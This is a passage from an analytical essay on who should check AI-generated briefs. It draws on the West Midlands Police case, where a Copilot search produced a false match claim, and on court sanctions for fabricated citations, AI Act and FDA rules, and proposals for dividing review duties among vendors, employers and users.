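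Copilot may have contributed to those errors too. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs who had seen confidential evidence, attributes some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query but doesn't specify which. People also introduced errors. The police report said 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200.

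The advisory group decided to exclude Maccabi's fans on 16 October, a week before the written report, so the report can't have caused the original ban. Cooke found that the force's oral briefings before that decision were mostly accurate. After public criticism, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This time it had the written report, and the ban stayed in place.

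AI-generated claims may still have influenced the first decision. On 10 October, a senior officer sent the group's chair a letter about Amsterdam, and the MPs found that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Cooke also points out that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when deciding what to recommend. Nobody can say how much difference this made, since the force also had real intelligence about protests and about threats to the visiting fans.

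### Who could have checked it

Each of the readers below could have checked the match, the claims about Amsterdam or the origin of the text.

| Reader | What the reader could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence manager | The match, against a fixture list | Emailed Copilot's answer to the silver commander |
| Silver commander | The source of the answer | Put it in his plan and later in the written report |
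| Senior officers at the gold meeting | The source of the answer | The claim stayed in the plan |
| Intelligence "bronze" commander | The whole report, before it left the force | Took no part in preparing it |
| Safety Advisory Group | The match and the public record of events in Amsterdam | Didn't challenge the evidence enough, according to the MPs |
| Police and crime commissioner, who holds the force to account | The claims about Amsterdam, against an official Dutch report | Quoted the Dutch report to MPs but said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence |
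| Chief constable | The origin of the false match, by asking for the search records | Twice gave MPs a wrong account |

Checking the match would have taken a minute, and the force had started in the right place. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford said that an officer had searched the national police football system, found nothing relevant and then turned to Google. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that Maccabi had played in the country but the system had no record of incidents. Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, suggested that this was the answer the force needed. An empty search result can be useful information, and that information is lost when a tool fills the gap with a plausible match.

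The intelligence bronze commander's absence may have mattered most. This officer's job was to collate and assess information for the other commanders, which might have worked as a check on the report. But Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence structure.

Reporters at *The Sunday Times* did what the official readers hadn't. They obtained the report and asked the Dutch police about it.

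*West Midlands Police* (Jones, 2026) reports that the policing minister wrote to the force on 24 November asking it to clarify where its intelligence came from. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them, "We do not use AI." When the committee's chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. He learned about Copilot on 9 January and wrote to correct his evidence on 12 January, seven weeks after the minister's letter.

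The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he hadn't intentionally misled it. But other people in the force knew about Copilot by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out for himself.

### What a record of the text's origin would have changed

If the claim had been labelled "Copilot search, 5 September 2025, no source opened" from the start, the silver commander would have known that nobody had verified it and had a reason to check it or leave it out of the report. The chief constable could also have answered the MPs in one sentence.

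The label would have helped the chief constable, but it might not have stopped the claim. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's view of Maccabi's fans, and people who already believe a conclusion may not look hard at a label that casts doubt on the evidence. A label also depends on someone adding it. According to Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, the committee's chair told the Commons that the force was considering AI at the time but hadn't yet authorised it. An employee who uses an unapproved tool has a good reason not to mention it, so if an employer only bans AI, managers may tell outsiders in good faith that nobody uses it. An employer should therefore provide an approved tool that automatically records the origin of each claim.

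Claims made by people also need a record. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police on 1 October made handwritten notes, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. As a result, Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said.

In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. The staff member is being investigated for possible gross misconduct. So are Guildford and a senior officer who helped compile the report, because they may have failed to ensure that it was accurate. The IOPC has made no findings against any of the five, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

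The inspectorate's final report, published in September, recommends that chief constables put "robust quality assurance checks" around AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output. In October, police forces in England and Wales were under instructions to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*, Thorne (2026) links the pause to concerns about accuracy and provenance.

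### What the rules require

Few rules mention briefs, but several govern the people who use them. Vendors' contracts usually leave checking to the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate and require it to warn its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. OpenAI's terms require users to check output for accuracy before using or sharing it. These contracts divide responsibility between the vendor and the firm, but they don't reduce the firm's duties to its clients, who aren't parties to them.

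The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on the product's maker. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so an employer must do more than add review to a junior employee's job description.

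Most briefs fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, some police work and helping judges research facts and law, but not preparing an adviser for a call about a couple's investments. Article 6 exempts even a listed use if the system only performs a preparatory task for an assessment, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. A vendor could try to use that exemption for a judge's hearing notes. The exemption rests on the assumption that preparation has little effect on the decision that follows, which is doubtful because people in experiments readily adopted an AI's answer.

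The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council have both backed moving the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Federal law exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient about software that offers a single recommendation, but the review condition is in the statute and still applies.

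A pre-visit summary that suggests a diagnosis will meet this condition more easily if it shows the test results and notes behind the suggestion. But the condition requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis for the suggestion, so a product could qualify even if every doctor read its reports for 15 seconds, as the specialists in the Chinese hospital trial did. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a developer can't use it for a product that advises patients on their own treatment.

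American lawyers have more specific guidance in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies their existing professional duties to generative AI. These duties include competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision of colleagues. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts and found them accurate. This is sensible for a stable tool and similar documents, but a firm would need to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. The opinion is advisory, and lawyers remain bound by their state's professional rules.

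Courts have punished lawyers who didn't check their briefs. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case from 2025, a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at another firm. They used it in the brief without checking the citations or knowing that AI had produced them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, a private judge handling part of the case, wrote that the false citations had almost persuaded him. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but didn't penalize the individual lawyers.

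In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama two months later, the judge did the reverse. One lawyer had added false citations from ChatGPT to two motions. The judge reprimanded him and two colleagues whose names were on the filings and removed all three from the case, but didn't sanction their firm, which had warned its staff about AI. Both cases concerned documents that lawyers had filed in court. If the same outline had been only a lawyer's private notes for a hearing, the opposing side would have had no citations to look up.

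Financial rules put much of the responsibility on firms. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and the firm keeps final responsibility for supervision. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, including tools from outside vendors. An adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission owes her clients a fiduciary duty, and her firm must have written compliance policies and review them every year. None of these rules specifies how many claims in a brief she must check. But if she tells a couple to sell shares because a brief counted one account twice, she will have a weak defence if she relies on the vendor's warning to check the figures.

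### Whether review only moves the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish and the policy scholar Ben Green have argued that making a person responsible for an automated system can protect its makers more than the public. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest person is blamed when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the machines had helped to confuse the operators.

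*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to frontline staff. He proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review.

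The advisory group in Birmingham fits Green's argument well. It was held responsible for the police's recommendation because it had reviewed it, though it could hardly have overturned it. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police were the main driver of the ban, and that such groups aren't equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. Yet in November 2025 the police and crime commissioner told MPs that "accountability and liability" for the decision lay with the group.

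Elish's argument fits less well. The intelligence manager was closest to the machine but could have looked up the match in a minute, and the investigators have also investigated people of much higher rank. But the IOPC's remit doesn't cover vendors, so its investigation can't settle whether Microsoft bears any responsibility.

The best reply to Elish and Green is that users often have information nobody else does. A vendor can't know that "J." in a note means Joan, that Ruth Adler seemed in no hurry to sell her company, or which claim an adviser is about to act on. If users had no duty to check, no one would be there to catch the errors that only someone with this information could notice.

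This reply is convincing for claims about people the user has met, but much weaker for errors that start in the software. Suppose a faulty connector counts one account twice in each of 1,000 households' briefs. If each household's adviser has a 20 percent chance of noticing, about 800 advisers will go into their meetings with a wrong total. The vendor could find the fault with one test and fix it for everyone. Treating those 800 misses as individual failures of diligence would be unfair and wasteful.

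The reply also fails when the user has the right context but no time to use it. An adviser with eight meetings a day needs 80 minutes to give each brief a ten-minute review. If her employer books the meetings back to back, it has assigned her a duty she can't carry out. A trainee who isn't allowed to delay a meeting or discard a brief is in a similar position. It is fair to hold a user responsible for missing an error if she had access to the source, the knowledge to understand it, enough time, and the authority to reject the brief. If any of these is missing, the employer should answer for the error, because it decided to rely on her review.

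### Dividing the work

Each party should take on the checks that it can do most cheaply and reliably.

| | Duties | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Link claims to sources, test connectors and calculations, publish error rates, tell customers about faults | Model version, files searched, passage behind each claim, automatic checks and their results |
| Employer | Approve tools and uses, name a reviewer, provide time and access to sources, measure how many errors get through | Approved uses, the reviewer for each kind of brief, test results, errors found and what changed as a result |
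| User | Check the claims she will act on, use her knowledge of the people involved, say what she hasn't verified | Claims checked, corrections made, unverified claims passed to someone else |

The firm should answer to the client for the whole brief, because the client chose the firm, and the firm chose the vendor, the workload and the reviewer. The firm can recover its losses from the vendor if the contract allows, so it should negotiate liability for connector faults and copying errors before it signs. Small firms will have little power to change a large vendor's standard terms, but they can still choose which tasks they give the product.

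An employer can show that it took review seriously by producing the results of its seeded-error tests and the changes it made when the results were poor. A policy telling staff to "verify all outputs" shows only that the employer knew about the risk.

The user's record should take almost no effort, or she will stop keeping it. The product can log which sources she opened and what she edited. She needs to add something only when she checked a claim another way, such as by phoning the client, or when she passes a claim to someone else. If she copies the balance of the joint account into an email to a colleague, she should include the link to the custodian's statement and the date of her check. At West Midlands Police, the claim about West Ham needed such a record by the afternoon of 5 September, when the person who had run the search first passed it on.

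These records contain private information about clients, and a court could order the firm to hand over a log of ignored warnings, so some managers may prefer to keep none. But without a log, a careful adviser can't prove that she opened the right statement, and the firm can't tell whether an error came from the vendor's connector or its own files.

### When the user's review is not enough

A firm can decide whether its advisers' review is enough by setting a limit on the errors it will tolerate. Suppose 3 percent of briefs contain an error that could seriously harm a client, and the firm will accept such errors in no more than 1 percent of the briefs its advisers use. Advisers then have to catch at least two-thirds of these errors. If tests show that they catch only 40 percent, serious errors will remain in 1.8 percent of briefs, which is more than the firm will accept.

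| Arrangement | Briefs with a serious error after review |
|---|---|
| Adviser alone, catching 40% | 1.8% |
| Adviser, then a second reader who catches 40% of what is left | 1.1% |
| Software that removes half of the errors, then the adviser | 0.9% |
| Software, adviser and second reader | 0.5% |

The figures are based on the assumption that each check is equally good at finding the errors the others missed. Real checks overlap, so the firm should test all the checks together.

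A second reader is most useful when an error could do serious or permanent harm and the user doesn't know the subject well or already favours a conclusion. Article 14 of the AI Act is a precedent. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The second reader of a brief should likewise start from the sources. The advisory group in Birmingham provided additional readers, but they relied on the same document as everyone else. If a second reader only skims the brief and catches 4 percent of the remaining errors, the 1.8 percent in the example falls only to about 1.7 percent.

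Automatic checks suit claims that someone else has already recorded reliably, such as account balances, court deadlines, legal citations and football fixtures. They can't establish whether Jack or Joan was uneasy about shares. A firm should use automatic checks whenever it produces more briefs than its staff have time to review, because software can compare every balance with the custodian's records overnight.

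Sometimes nobody available can check the output. A patient at home may be unable to judge a drug interaction, and an adviser may have no source against which to check a claim from the open web about a stranger. Reviewers may also still miss too many errors after a firm has added a second reader and automatic checks. In these cases, the product should do less. A patient's version could organise her symptoms and questions and leave drug interactions to a pharmacist. An adviser's version could quote from the file without suggesting trades. A police version could search only match reports and official fixture lists, and leave the line about a West Ham match blank if it found no such match.
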